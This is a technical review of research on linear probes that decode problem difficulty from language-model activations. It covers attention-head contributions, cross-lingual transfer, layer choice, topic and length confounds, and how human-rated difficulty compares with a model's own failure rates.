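An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. Each head collects information from earlier tokens into a short vector. An output matrix converts these vectors into one contribution per head, and the layer adds them to the residual stream. Because this last step is linear, researchers can measure how far each head pushes the activation along a difficulty direction.

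Lee and colleagues did this with a probe trained on DeepMath's levels, which GPT-4o assigned. The probe, with weights w, reads the last token at the final layer. To score one head, they set the outputs of all the other heads to zero, apply the output matrix to get a contribution z, and compute

s = z·w / ‖w‖

which is how far z extends along w. They average s over problems at level 9 and over problems at level 3, and subtract the second average from the first. A head with a positive difference pushes the activation toward "hard" more on hard problems than on easy ones, and a head with a negative difference does the opposite.

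For example, let w = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. If a head contributes (2, 1) on an average hard problem and (1, 0.5) on an average easy one, its scores are 2.0 and 1.0, a difference of +1.0. If another head contributes (−1, 0.5) on hard problems and (0.5, 0.5) on easy ones, its scores are −0.2 and 0.7, a difference of −0.9. Together the two heads separate hard from easy problems by only 0.1, because their large individual differences nearly cancel.

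In the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, heads 10 to 13 had clearly negative differences and heads 7, 8, 16 and 23 clearly positive ones. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model from the same family, heads 10 to 13 had positive differences instead. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the pattern was faint, and only head 14 stood out. Lee and colleagues suggest that the quality of a model's training may explain why the models differ. They also tested the heads by changing their outputs, with mixed results across the three models.

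The pattern in the Llama model's heads is faint, but the probe works nearly as well there as in the Qwen model, with a ρ with the DeepMath levels of 0.820 compared with 0.846. This is probably because the last layer's heads contribute only a small part of the final activation. The rest comes from that layer's feed-forward block, which processes each token separately after attention, and from what earlier layers added to the residual stream. In Llama, most of the difficulty information may already be in the stream before the last layer's heads add to it.

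This also weakens the claim that the last layer plays the dominant role. Lee and colleagues found that attention heads in early layers barely distinguish hard problems from easy ones, but they measured this along a direction fitted to the final layer. An early layer could represent difficulty along another direction, and this method would miss it. Testing the early layers fairly requires a separate probe for each layer. Lugoloobi and Russell trained such probes, and their best Codeforces probe for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was at layer 16.

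Other researchers have looked for the difficulty signal in individual neurons, the units inside the feed-forward blocks. In *Breaking the Pre-Sampling Barrier*, Yoon, Jeong and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on neuron activations at the last token of the input, using only the easiest and hardest of MATH's five levels as labels. They describe the probe's input neurons as a sparse, difficulty-sensitive set, but the selection rule in the paper keeps any neuron whose average activation is higher on the easier group. About half of all neurons would pass that test by chance, so the probe may well work, but it isn't good evidence that a few neurons hold the signal.

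A more direct test suggests the opposite, that the signal is spread thinly over much of a layer. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 1,040 planning questions, such as whether an action is possible in a given situation. They used the results of several models to give each question two difficulty scores, one for reasoning about single actions and another for working out which situations are reachable. For each score, they compared a probe on the 50 entries of one layer's feed-forward output in Qwen3.5-27B that tracked the score most closely with a probe on all 5,120 entries. The 50-entry probe had a squared error of 1.53 on the first score, against 1.25 for the full probe, and 4.75 against 4.18 on the second. Almost every entry had a statistically significant correlation with one of the scores, though with 1,040 questions even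 a correlation of about 0.06 is significant.

Difficulty also isn't among the most prominent features of the activations. When Lee and colleagues reduced the activations to a few dimensions to plot them, problems of different difficulty levels overlapped, although the probe could rank them well using the full vectors. Problems presumably differ more in topic, wording and length than in difficulty, and those differences dominate the plots.

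### One probe, 21 languages

If a probe trained on English problems can also rank similar problems in Japanese by difficulty, it can't depend on particular English words. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models*, using GPT-5.1 to translate all 3,975 problems of E2H-AMC into 20 other languages. They used 70% of the problems for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing, with the same split in every language so that no probe was tested on a translation of a problem it was trained on. At every layer of four models, they trained one ridge probe per language on the activation at the last token of the prompt and tested it on all 21 languages.

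| Model (layers) | Same language: ρ | Best layer | Different language: ρ | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (32) | 0.82 | 30.1 | 0.78 | 15.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B (28) | 0.80 | 24.1 | 0.76 | 9.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B (16) | 0.79 | 14.2 | 0.75 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-8B (36) | 0.86 | 19.9 | 0.79 | 13.0 |

The layer numbers are averages over languages or pairs of languages. A probe loses only about 0.04 to 0.06 when tested on a language it wasn't trained on. Civelli and colleagues report strong transfer even for Swahili, which had by far the lowest score on an automatic check of translation quality. In all four models, the best layer for this transfer comes earlier than the best layer for a single language.

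The choice of layer affects a probe's performance on other languages more than on its own. For Llama-3.1-8B, using the layer that is best for the probe's own language gives a ρ on other languages 0.19 below that of the best layer for each language pair. Using the earlier layer that is best for transfer lowers ρ on the probe's own language by only 0.02. Civelli and colleagues conclude that the models first form a language-independent estimate of difficulty, which later layers refine into language-specific forms.

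The loss in the late layers suggests that the direction itself changes between languages. Suppose that translating a problem from English to Japanese only added a fixed vector c to its activation. The probe's score would become w·(h + c) = w·h + w·c, which adds the same constant to every problem's score, so the ranking within Japanese, and therefore ρ, would not change. So either difficulty lies along a different direction in each language at those layers, or the late activations contain other language-specific information that varies along w. One source of such information would be the model's preparation, near its output, of the first word of an answer in the right language. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and "refinement" overstates a gain of 0.02.

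The transfer result barely changed after a correction to how the ridge penalty was chosen. Civelli and colleagues used the test problems to choose it in their January preprint, but used the validation problems in the version published in July. The Llama-3.1-8B scores fell only from 0.822 to 0.816 within a language and from 0.783 to 0.775 across languages. The published scores still use the best layer for each pair of languages, apparently judged on the test set, so they are probably slightly too high, though this wouldn't produce transfer where there was none.

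### Why studies disagree about the best layer

The layer where difficulty is easiest to read is not consistent across these results. In Lugoloobi and Russell's experiments, the signal peaks in the middle of the large Llama models and late in the large Qwen models. In the multilingual study, it peaks late in the Llama models and near the middle of Qwen3-8B. Huang and colleagues found that the best layer for planning difficulty was layer 13 in Qwen3.5-9B and layer 52 in Qwen3.5-27B.

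Much of this disagreement is probably about very small differences. Llama-3.1-8B's own-language score changes by only 0.02 between its late peak and an earlier layer near the middle of the network, while the standard error of ρ on the roughly 600 test problems is about 0.014. When many layers are nearly tied, noise determines which one scores highest. Between the January and July versions of the multilingual study, Qwen3-8B's average best layer for a single language moved from 14.3 to 19.9, while its ρ barely changed (0.849 and 0.855). The two versions used the same model and problems, and differed only in the split and the way of choosing the penalty. Such near-ties are to be expected in a residual stream, where later layers carry forward what earlier ones have added.

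The best layer also depends on the labels and problems. When Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes to predict the success of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the best layer was 27 for MATH, 23 for GSM8K and 13 for AIME. Chance may again partly explain the difference, since the AIME validation set had only 149 problems, but probes could also need different information for different problem sets. For example, a probe may be able to tell a school contest from an olympiad using early layers, while ranking problems within one contest may require information that appears later or not at all.

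Researchers also mean different things by the "best" layer. For Lugoloobi and Russell, it is the layer with the highest ρ on similar problems in the same language. If judged by the transfer results, it would be a layer where the direction stays the same across languages. Huang and colleagues picked the layer that did best on types of planning task missing from the training data. Lee and colleagues fitted their probe only at the final layer, so they couldn't have found a better layer earlier in the model.

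A plot of ρ against layer is more useful than the number of the highest-scoring layer, particularly if it shows where the score first comes close to its maximum. That point better indicates when the information becomes available, although it doesn't show where the model uses it.

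## Whether the probe reads difficulty or something that goes with it

Hard problems tend to differ from easy ones in topic, wording, length and source. A problem from HMMT is more likely than one from the AMC 8 to mention polynomials, and it is written for older students. A probe trained on a mixture of contests could reach a high ρ by recognising clues like these. Testing it on new problems from the same mixture wouldn't expose this, because the same clues work there too.

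### Control tasks and partial correlation

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed giving the probe a second task that it can only learn by memorising. The real task was to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. In the control task, every distinct word gets a random part of speech, so "dog" might count as a preposition wherever it appears. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored about the same on the real task (97.3%) but 92.8% on the control task, so its selectivity was only 4.5.

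This doesn't carry over directly to difficulty, because words recur between training and test sentences but each problem appears only once. If every problem got a random difficulty, no probe could predict the labels of new problems, so all probes would look perfectly selective. Contests and topics do recur, so a useful control would randomise labels so that a probe could learn only the contest or topic.

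The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which hidden states from a model's reasoning lead to a right answer when copied into another run. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. To test for this, a control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which leaves position as the only useful clue. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

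The equivalent control for difficulty is to shuffle the scores at random among the problems within each contest, such as the AMC 10. A probe trained on these labels can learn only how hard each contest is on average. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Lugoloobi and colleagues report this control.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that a high control score may reflect information in the activations, such as which word is present, rather than the probe's capacity to memorise. That is a problem for anyone using control tasks to choose between types of probe. It matters less here, because the control should measure how much the activations reveal about which contest a problem came from.

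Partial correlation removes a suspected clue by calculation. In this invented example, a probe ranks six problems from two topics:

| Topic | True rank | Probe's rank |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1 | 1 |
| Arithmetic | 2 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 |
| Combinatorics | 4 | 5 |
| Combinatorics | 5 | 6 |
| Combinatorics | 6 | 4 |

The squared rank differences add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − 48/210 = 0.77. To control for topic, the researcher subtracts each topic's average rank from both columns. The true ranks become −1, 0, 1, −1, 0, 1 and the probe's become −1, 1, 0, 0, 1, −1. The products of the pairs add up to zero, so the partial correlation is 0, and the original 0.77 comes entirely from the probe telling combinatorics from arithmetic. For a numerical control such as length, the researcher fits a line predicting each column from length and correlates the two sets of residuals.

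### Words and length

Lugoloobi and colleagues compared their probes with two text baselines on E2H-AMC, both fitted to the same human difficulty scores. One baseline uses only the number of words in the problem. The other uses TF-IDF, which represents a problem by how often each word occurs in it, with more weight on words that are rare across the collection. This weight is usually the natural logarithm of the total number of problems divided by the number containing the word. A word in every problem gets a weight of 0, and a word in one problem out of a hundred gets 4.6. The researchers reduced words to their dictionary forms, dropped common ones such as "the", and fitted a ridge regression.

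| ρ with human difficulty | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPT-OSS-20B, low to high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.83–0.84 |
| TF-IDF | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Length | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

A list of words with no grammar gets most of the way to the probe's score. This makes the 0.87 less impressive than it looks beside a guessing score of zero, but the rest of the gap is still substantial. If the probe's correlation with difficulty is a and the baseline's is a smaller number b, the probe's partial correlation after controlling for the baseline's prediction must be at least

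√((a² − b²)/(1 − b²)).

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B this is √((0.87² − 0.72²)/(1 − 0.72²)) = 0.70, and for GPT-OSS-20B at medium or high effort it is 0.56. So the probe must contain a good deal of information about difficulty that this baseline lacks.

That information could still be about topic. The TF-IDF model was trained on only 640 problems, so it has no weight for a word that appears in none of them. A language model is trained on enough text to associate such a word with number theory or geometry, and a probe can use that association. A fairer baseline would be a text model that also represents which words are related.

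Length is a weak alternative explanation on these problems, perhaps because they are all fairly short (100 tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 35). It may matter more for predicting where models fail. *Too long; didn't solve* (2026) found that all the models it analysed generally did worse on longer problem statements, although every problem fitted easily within their input limits. The paper leaves open whether length itself lowers performance or just accompanies more complex mathematics.

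Length can also distort measurements taken while a model reasons. Gjølbye and colleagues measured how directly a model's hidden states move during a solution. Harder problems had less direct paths in the uncorrected measurements, but more direct paths after the researchers corrected for length.

### The contest behind the score

A problem's E2H-AMC score depends partly on which contest it came from, because Ding and colleagues used AoPS contest ratings to put the contests on one scale. A problem that 30% of entrants solve therefore gets a higher score if it appeared in HMMT than if it appeared in the AMC 8.

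The four example problems that Ding and colleagues print have scores in the same order as the AoPS difficulty ratings of their contests. The AMC 10 problem scores 0.13 (the contest is rated 1 to 2), the AMC 12 problem 0.26 (1.5 to 2), the HMMT November problem 0.59 (3.5 to 5.25) and the HMMT February problem 0.78 (5.5 to 6). Ding and colleagues present this as a check on their scores, which is reasonable, but it also means that a probe can do well by recognising which contest a problem comes from.

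How well a probe could predict difficulty from the contest alone depends on how much scores vary within each contest. The paper plots the scores by contest but gives no correlation. Across the whole dataset, the standard deviation is 0.24. If it were 0.12 within each contest, a probe that predicted each problem's score as its contest's average would have a correlation of 0.87 with difficulty, as high as the best real probes. If it were 0.18, the correlation would be 0.68. The dataset is public, so the actual correlation would be easy to calculate.

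Contests are also easy to recognise. AIME answers must be whole numbers, so when the natural answer is a fraction m/n, the task is often to find m + n, where m and n are "relatively prime". TF-IDF could pick up that phrase. The problems date from 2000 to 2024 and many are on the web, so the language models' training data probably includes some of them, alongside the contest name and question number.

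### What is left after controlling for topic

The strongest evidence against the difficulty reading comes from a revised version of the paper by Lee and colleagues. Their probes predict DeepMath's levels, which GPT-4o assigned. They calculated the probe's partial correlation with the level after controlling for three things at once: the problem's topic, the length of the prompt, and the entropy of the model's first output token. (Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.)

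| Model | Probe's ρ | After all three controls |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.846 | 0.100 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.866 | 0.427 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.820 | 0.291 |

Lee and colleagues emphasise that the probe's correlation stays positive in all three models, and rightly conclude that the probe captures more than the model's uncertainty. But most of the correlation disappears, and for Qwen nearly all of it does.

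Topic probably accounts for nearly all of the fall in the probe's correlation, although the paper doesn't give results for each control separately. It does report entropy's correlation with the level, both on its own and after controlling for the probe. These figures imply that controlling for entropy alone would have left the probe with a partial correlation of about 0.79 for Qwen, 0.84 for the R1 distillation and 0.82 for Llama. The only length figure in the table, a token count, has a correlation of at most 0.25 with the level, which is too weak to make much difference.

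By the formula from the TF-IDF comparison, the probe's correlation could fall this far only if the three controls together predict the DeepMath level with a correlation of at least 0.84 for Qwen, 0.83 for the R1 distillation and 0.80 for Llama. Someone who knew a problem's topic and the other two controls could therefore predict its level about as well as the probe does, without reading the problem. This fits the suspicion that GPT-4o rated how advanced a topic is more than how hard the individual problem is.

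The result may therefore reflect the labels as much as the activations. If DeepMath's levels mostly follow topic, a probe trained on them will too. The E2H-AMC problems are all high-school mathematics, so topic may explain much less of the variation in their scores. The same partial correlation for those scores would be more informative than the one for DeepMath, but nobody appears to have published it.

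### Is topic a confound or part of difficulty?

A problem's topic is part of what makes it difficult. Most people would find a random problem in algebraic topology harder than a random problem in arithmetic, because it takes years of study to understand the question. Controlling for topic removes that difference, so a partial correlation of 0.10 doesn't mean that the other 0.75 was spurious.

Other features of a problem's text raise the same issue. *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026) generated plain-language explanations of why some benchmark questions are harder than others and used them as features to predict difficulty. Most of the explanations concern what the solver has to do, such as keeping track of several steps in which earlier results feed into later calculations. On GSM8K, a regression on these features predicted difficulty better than the other methods compared. A researcher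 who controlled for the number of such steps would remove difficulty itself.

The entropy of the model's first-token probabilities is a questionable control too. The model computes those probabilities from the last layer's activation at the end of the prompt, which is the same vector the probe reads. If the model's uncertainty is part of how it represents difficulty, controlling for entropy removes some of the signal the probe was meant to find.

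Partial correlations can also be low because random rating error makes up a larger share of the variance once topic is controlled for. Suppose the levels have a variance of 4, of which topic explains 3 and rating error accounts for 0.5. A perfect probe could reach a correlation of √(3.5/4) = 0.94 over all problems. Within topics the variance is only 1, half of it error, so the limit is √0.5 = 0.71. A score of 0.43 is better against that limit than it first appears, but 0.10 is poor against either limit.

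Whether a probe can rely on topic depends on its purpose. A probe that recognises topics is enough for a teacher who wants to sort mixed exercises from school level to university level. To support the claim that the model assesses the difficulty of each problem, though, the probe has to distinguish a hard geometry problem from an easy one, and the DeepMath results for Qwen give little sign that it can.

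### Transfer to MATH500

Another experiment by Lee and colleagues is more favourable. They applied the probes trained on DeepMath, without retraining, to MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH whose difficulty levels were assigned by people. These problems are mostly easier than DeepMath's.

| Model | ρ on MATH500 | Average ρ within subjects | Average prediction, level 1 to level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
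| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.467 | 0.492 | 2.33 to 4.56 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.246 | 0.220 | 3.26 to 3.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.410 | 0.430 | 3.23 to 4.40 |

The average prediction rises at every step from level 1 to level 5 in all three models. The Qwen probe orders two problems correctly about 70% of the time. Its ρ of 0.47 is well below the 0.85 on DeepMath, but even the pooled-model difficulty that Gjølbye and colleagues calculated correlated at only 0.42 with MATH levels.

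MATH has seven subjects, such as geometry and number theory. If the probe had learned only that some subjects are harder than others, its correlation within a subject would be near zero. The within-subject column shows that it is about the same as the overall correlation, so differences between broad subjects explain little of the transfer. Narrower topics could still explain some of it. Within number theory, for example, a probe could rate every modular arithmetic problem harder than every problem about counting factors. Contest source could also contribute, and the experiment doesn't control for source or length.

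An earlier check in the same paper gives much weaker evidence. The probe predicted lower difficulty for GSM8K's word problems than for DeepMath's problems, but the two sets differ in nearly every way, so almost any probe that had learned something about style or topic would do the same.

The three models rank in opposite orders on partial correlation and on transfer to MATH500. Qwen has the lowest partial correlation (0.10) and the best transfer (0.47), while the R1 distillation has the highest partial correlation (0.43) and the worst transfer (0.25). Three models are too few to explain this. Still, the Qwen probe, which looks like little more than a topic detector on DeepMath, ranks problems within a subject better than the other two on MATH500. This would be hard to explain if it detected only topic.

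Civelli and colleagues found that probes transfer across languages, which rules out a dependence on English wording but not on topic or source. A translated geometry problem is still a geometry problem from the same contest, with the same numbers, so a probe for topic or source should transfer just as well.

### Entropy and confidence

A model's uncertainty about how to answer may be a sign that the problem is hard, and it can be measured without difficulty labels. Of the ways to measure it, Lee and colleagues' first-token entropy takes the least compute. The entropy is 0.69 (−2 × 0.5 × ln 0.5) if the model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and 0.33 if the split is 0.9 and 0.1. On DeepMath, it correlated with difficulty level at 0.599 for Qwen, 0.387 for the R1 distillation and 0.175 for Llama, far below the probes. One likely reason is that a solution usually starts with a word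 such as "To" or "Let", and the choice between them has little to do with the mathematics.

For Qwen, entropy has a partial correlation of 0.372 with difficulty level after controlling for the probe. The probe's partial correlation in the earlier table is only 0.100, but that figure also controls for topic and length, so the comparison doesn't show that entropy is the better measure. For the other two models, entropy adds almost nothing beyond the probe.

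Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, tested a wider range of signals, though they measured difficulty by how often models failed. They gave eight open models 500 problems from E2H-AMC and 500 from HARP. For each model, they defined a problem's difficulty as the share of the other seven models that got it wrong.

Their most informative signals come from having a model answer a problem more than once. Perturbation inconsistency measures how often its answer changes when the problem is reworded, put in a different layout or translated into Chinese. Qwen3-8B answered seven such versions of a HARP problem about a complex number. It answered E twice and A three times, and twice gave no usable answer. Only four of the 21 possible pairs of answers agree (one pair of Es and three pairs of As), so the inconsistency is 17/21 = 0.81. Semantic entropy measures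 how widely seven answers to the unchanged problem vary in meaning.

| Signal on E2H-AMC | ρ, all problems | ρ, problems the model got right |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation inconsistency | 0.557 | 0.550 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.508 | 0.476 |
| Length of the model's solution | 0.489 | 0.588 |
| Average token entropy | 0.262 | 0.133 |

Asking the models to rate difficulty from 1 to 5 gave a ρ of 0.390, better than token entropy but worse than the signals from repeated answers. The right-hand column shows that most of these signals detect more than the model's own mistakes. Even among problems a model solves, it is less consistent on those that other models fail. Some of this inconsistency may come from formatting, though, because an answer the software can't extract counts as a disagreement.

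Perturbation inconsistency's 0.56 and the probe's 0.87 come from the same dataset but aren't directly comparable, because they use different labels. Bao and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.535 between their pooled difficulty and the human scores in E2H-AMC. When Lugoloobi and Russell trained probes on pooled-model labels, for GSM8K, their best ρ was 0.58, close to the result for perturbation inconsistency here, though on different problems. The probe's clear advantage may therefore be specific to human difficulty. Perturbation inconsistency also doesn't need the labelled problems that a probe is trained on, but it requires seven rewritten problems and seven full answers for each new problem, while a trained probe needs only one pass over the prompt.

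### Pairs that differ only in difficulty

A more decisive experiment would test whether the probe can identify the harder of two problems that match in topic, length and source. Guessing would be right half the time. Contest papers supply many such pairs. For example, 60% of entrants might have solved one combinatorics question on an AMC 12 paper, and 20% another of similar length. Because the same students sat both, the percentages can be compared directly, without the AoPS ratings or the other assumptions behind the E2H-AMC scores. Some of HMMT's rounds cover a single subject, so problems within one round already match in source and broad topic.

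The training labels would need the same care, because with the original scores, much of the probe's direction might distinguish contests, which wouldn't help compare two problems from the same contest. Subtracting each contest's average score before training would make the probe learn what separates problems within a contest. Question numbers could also leak difficulty, since AMC papers run roughly from easy to hard and a model may remember that a problem was number 23. Using contests held after the model's training data was collected would avoid this.

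Pairs written for the purpose could match even more closely. In the pairs that Yang and colleagues built, the harder problem contains every step of the easier one. This keeps the topic the same, but the harder problem is usually longer. A better pair would be "What is the sum of the first 20 odd numbers?" and "What is the sum of the first 20 prime numbers?" The questions differ by one word, and only the first has a simple formula. A large set would need many kinds of changes, so that no single word such as "prime" always marked the harder problem.

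With 400 pairs, the standard error of the probe's accuracy would be about 2.5 percentage points, small enough to distinguish a true accuracy of 60% from guessing. The TF-IDF baseline, a stronger text model and the confidence signals should all be tested on the same pairs. If the probe got 70% right while the text baselines stayed near 50%, topic, length and source could not explain its accuracy. If the probe also stayed near 50%, its high correlations on mixed collections would mostly reflect the kind of problem.

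## Human difficulty against the model's own failures

In October 2025, Lugoloobi and Russell reported that probes with a ρ of 0.88 on AMC problems reached only 0.58 on GSM8K. The AMC labels come from students' results and the GSM8K labels from language models' results. They concluded that models represent what people find hard much better than what language models find hard. The best GSM8K score among all their models (0.580) was below the worst AMC score (0.820). Increasing model size also helped less on GSM8K, where the scaling exponent was 0.020, compared with 0.045 on AMC.

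### Why AMC and GSM8K couldn't settle it

The comparison changes the problems along with the labels, and GSM8K's word problems probably vary less in difficulty than the AMC collection. A narrower range of difficulty lowers a correlation even when the probe's typical error stays the same. If r is the correlation over the wide range and k is the narrow spread divided by the wide one, the new correlation is

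r′ = kr / √(1 − r² + k²r²).

If GSM8K's problems were a bit more than a third as spread out in difficulty as the AMC ones (k = 0.38), r would drop from 0.88 to 0.58, which would account for the whole gap. The published scores can't confirm or rule this out, because the two collections have no common scale.

The Codeforces results also suggest that a probe's score depends heavily on the problems themselves. AMC and Codeforces both have difficulty labels that come from people, but the probe for Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.838 on AMC and 0.561 on Codeforces, a gap of 0.28. It scored 0.506 on GSM8K, which isn't human-labelled, only 0.06 below its Codeforces score.

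The GSM8K labels are also wrong for this question because they pool the results of many leaderboard models. A problem that weak models failed in 2023 keeps its high difficulty score even if Llama-3.1-70B solves it every time. A model could represent its own chances of success perfectly, and its probe would still do badly on these labels. Lugoloobi and Russell recognized part of this, describing the result as being about how hard the problems are for *other* models. They also suggested that model-derived labels are noisy, but pooling many models should remove most of the noise.

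### People and models stumble on different problems

Difficulty for students and difficulty for models correlate only weakly when both take the same exam. Li and colleagues fitted a Rasch model to the answers of 21 language models, treating each one as a student. The resulting difficulty estimates correlated with student difficulty at ρ = 0.39 on SAT mathematics, about 0.3 on two tests of reading and writing, and 0.13 on a medical licensing exam.

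Much of this disagreement comes from questions that are hard for students but easy for models. On SAT mathematics, 32% of the questions in the hardest third for students could be solved by at least 90% of the models. In the easiest third, only 1.3% of the questions were too hard for most models. The models' results can't be used to rank the questions that nearly every model gets right, and this alone lowers the correlation.

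Park and colleagues used finer labels, based on the error rates of Korean examinees. These rates explained 27% of the question-to-question variation in the models' average accuracy when the models answered directly and 18% when they reasoned first. These figures correspond to correlations of about 0.52 and 0.42.

But reasoning didn't make every model less like the examinees. Park and colleagues also fitted a line for each model, predicting its error rate on a question from the examinees' error rate. A slope of 1 means the model's error rate rises as fast as the examinees'. For Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that fails nearly everything when it answers directly, reasoning raised the slope from 0.44 to 0.88. For the strongest models, reasoning lowered the slope to below 0.4, partly because a model that hardly ever fails must have a shallow slope.

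### Both labels on the same problems

Lugoloobi and colleagues (2026) removed the two main flaws of the 2025 comparison. They fitted two sets of probes to the same activations, taken from one model on the E2H-AMC problems, and used the same fitting procedure for both. One set was fitted to the students' difficulty scores and the other to the model's own success rate.

| ρ on the test problems | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | Medium | High |
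|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Own success rate | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Probes predict human difficulty better than the model's own failures in every column, which supports an improved version of the 2025 finding. The size of the gap is still unexplained, and label noise is the obvious candidate.

Noise is a weak explanation for the gap between 0.64 and 0.87 in the Qwen models. Each success rate comes from 50 attempts. For the two invented models in the earlier discussion of label noise, 50 attempts capped the correlation at 0.98 and 0.93. Dividing 0.64 by those caps gives 0.65 and 0.69, still far from 0.87. Ties alone could lower a ρ of 0.87 to 0.64 only if about 77% of the problems shared a single success rate, which is hard to believe for a collection this varied and a model that solves about a third of AIME problems.

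For GPT-OSS-20B, with five attempts per problem and few failures at high effort, noise is a much better explanation.

### What the words already give away

A text baseline shows the same gap. TF-IDF, which uses only the problem's words and no activations, had a ρ of 0.72 to 0.74 with human difficulty but did much worse with the model's own success rate.

| Own success rate and human difficulty (ρ) | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | Medium | High |
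|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF, own success | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Probe minus TF-IDF, own success | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Probe minus TF-IDF, human difficulty | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The last two rows are calculated from the paper's figures; Lugoloobi and colleagues don't make these calculations. In all five columns, the activations add more to the word list when predicting the model's own success than when predicting human difficulty, although the headline numbers suggest the opposite.

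The result of the subtraction depends on the scale, because a predictor that starts at 0.72 has less room to improve than one that starts at 0.47. The activations close 35% to 54% of the remaining distance to a perfect score for human difficulty, but only 20% to 32% for the model's own success. This measure is also biased, because noisy success rates make a perfect score unattainable, so neither calculation shows which quantity the activations represent better.

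The gap between the two labels is larger for the word list than for the probe in all five columns. This comparison doesn't depend on the choice of scale. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the gap is 0.25 for the word list and 0.23 for the probe. For GPT-OSS-20B at high effort, it is 0.49 for the word list and 0.43 for the probe. Human difficulty is therefore easier to decode partly because it is easier to predict even from the problem's words alone, so the gap isn't evidence that these models specifically encode a human point of view.

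Problem length is an exception. Its correlation (ρ) is 0.15 with human difficulty and 0.19 to 0.30 with the models' own success, so a longer problem statement predicts failure by the models slightly better than it predicts difficulty for students.

### Which one predicts failure

The more important test for predicting when a model will fail is whether the own-success probe does so better than human difficulty. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran this test on GPT-OSS-20B, defining failure by majority vote over five attempts. The probe predicted failure better than human difficulty did at all three levels of reasoning effort.

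This comparison used the students' difficulty score itself rather than a probe's estimate of it. An estimate would probably have predicted the model's failures even less well. So models encode human difficulty "better" in the sense that it is easier to decode, but probes trained on a model's own results are better at predicting its failures.

The own-success probe also seems to contain more than a blurred copy of human difficulty. At low effort, its predictions had a ρ of about 0.65 with human difficulty. Its ρ with the actual success rate was 0.58. If human difficulty tracks the success rate no better than the probe does, the probe's partial correlation with success, after controlling for human difficulty, is at least

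(0.58 − 0.65 × 0.58) / √((1 − 0.65²)(1 − 0.58²)) = 0.33.

At high effort, where the probe's predictions correlated with human difficulty at about ρ = 0.45, the same calculation gives at least 0.27. These figures are rough because the 0.65 and 0.45 are approximate and the published comparison with human difficulty used majority votes rather than success rates. They still suggest that the probe's predictions contain a modest amount of information about the model's failures that the students' results lack.

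The fall from 0.65 to 0.45 is the paper's main evidence that human difficulty and the model's own failures diverge as reasoning increases. The Korean exam results also support this for strong models. But the probe at high effort was also trained on poorer labels, with more ties and fewer failures. That would lower its agreement with any measure, so it is unclear how much of the divergence is real.

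### More reasoning, weaker probes

Lugoloobi and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether GPT-OSS-20B's majority vote would be right. Averaged over three mathematics datasets, the AUROC fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.70 at medium and 0.64 at high, while the model's accuracy rose. The pattern is less consistent within individual datasets. The table adds E2H-AMC, which isn't part of the average, and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems where the model succeeds if at least one of five programs passes the tests.

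| AUROC | Linear, low effort | Linear, medium | Linear, high | Non-linear, high | TF-IDF, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.855 | 0.823 | 0.771 to 0.783 |
| GSM8K | 0.767 | 0.660 | 0.680 | 0.610 | 0.670 to 0.627 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.731 | 0.600 | 0.375 | 0.858 | 0.602 to 0.339 |
| E2H-AMC | 0.793 | 0.735 | 0.691 | 0.691 | 0.692 to 0.625 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.69 | not given | 0.66 to 0.64 |

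Most of the fall in the average comes from AIME 2025. Without it, the average falls only from 0.81 to 0.77. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, and at high effort the model solved 28 of them (93.3%) and failed two. The AUROC is therefore computed from 2 × 28 = 56 pairs, and 0.375 means that the probe ordered 21 of them correctly. With so few failures, the standard error is around 0.2. Another table in the same paper gives 0.286 for what looks like the same setting, or 16 of the 56 pairs.

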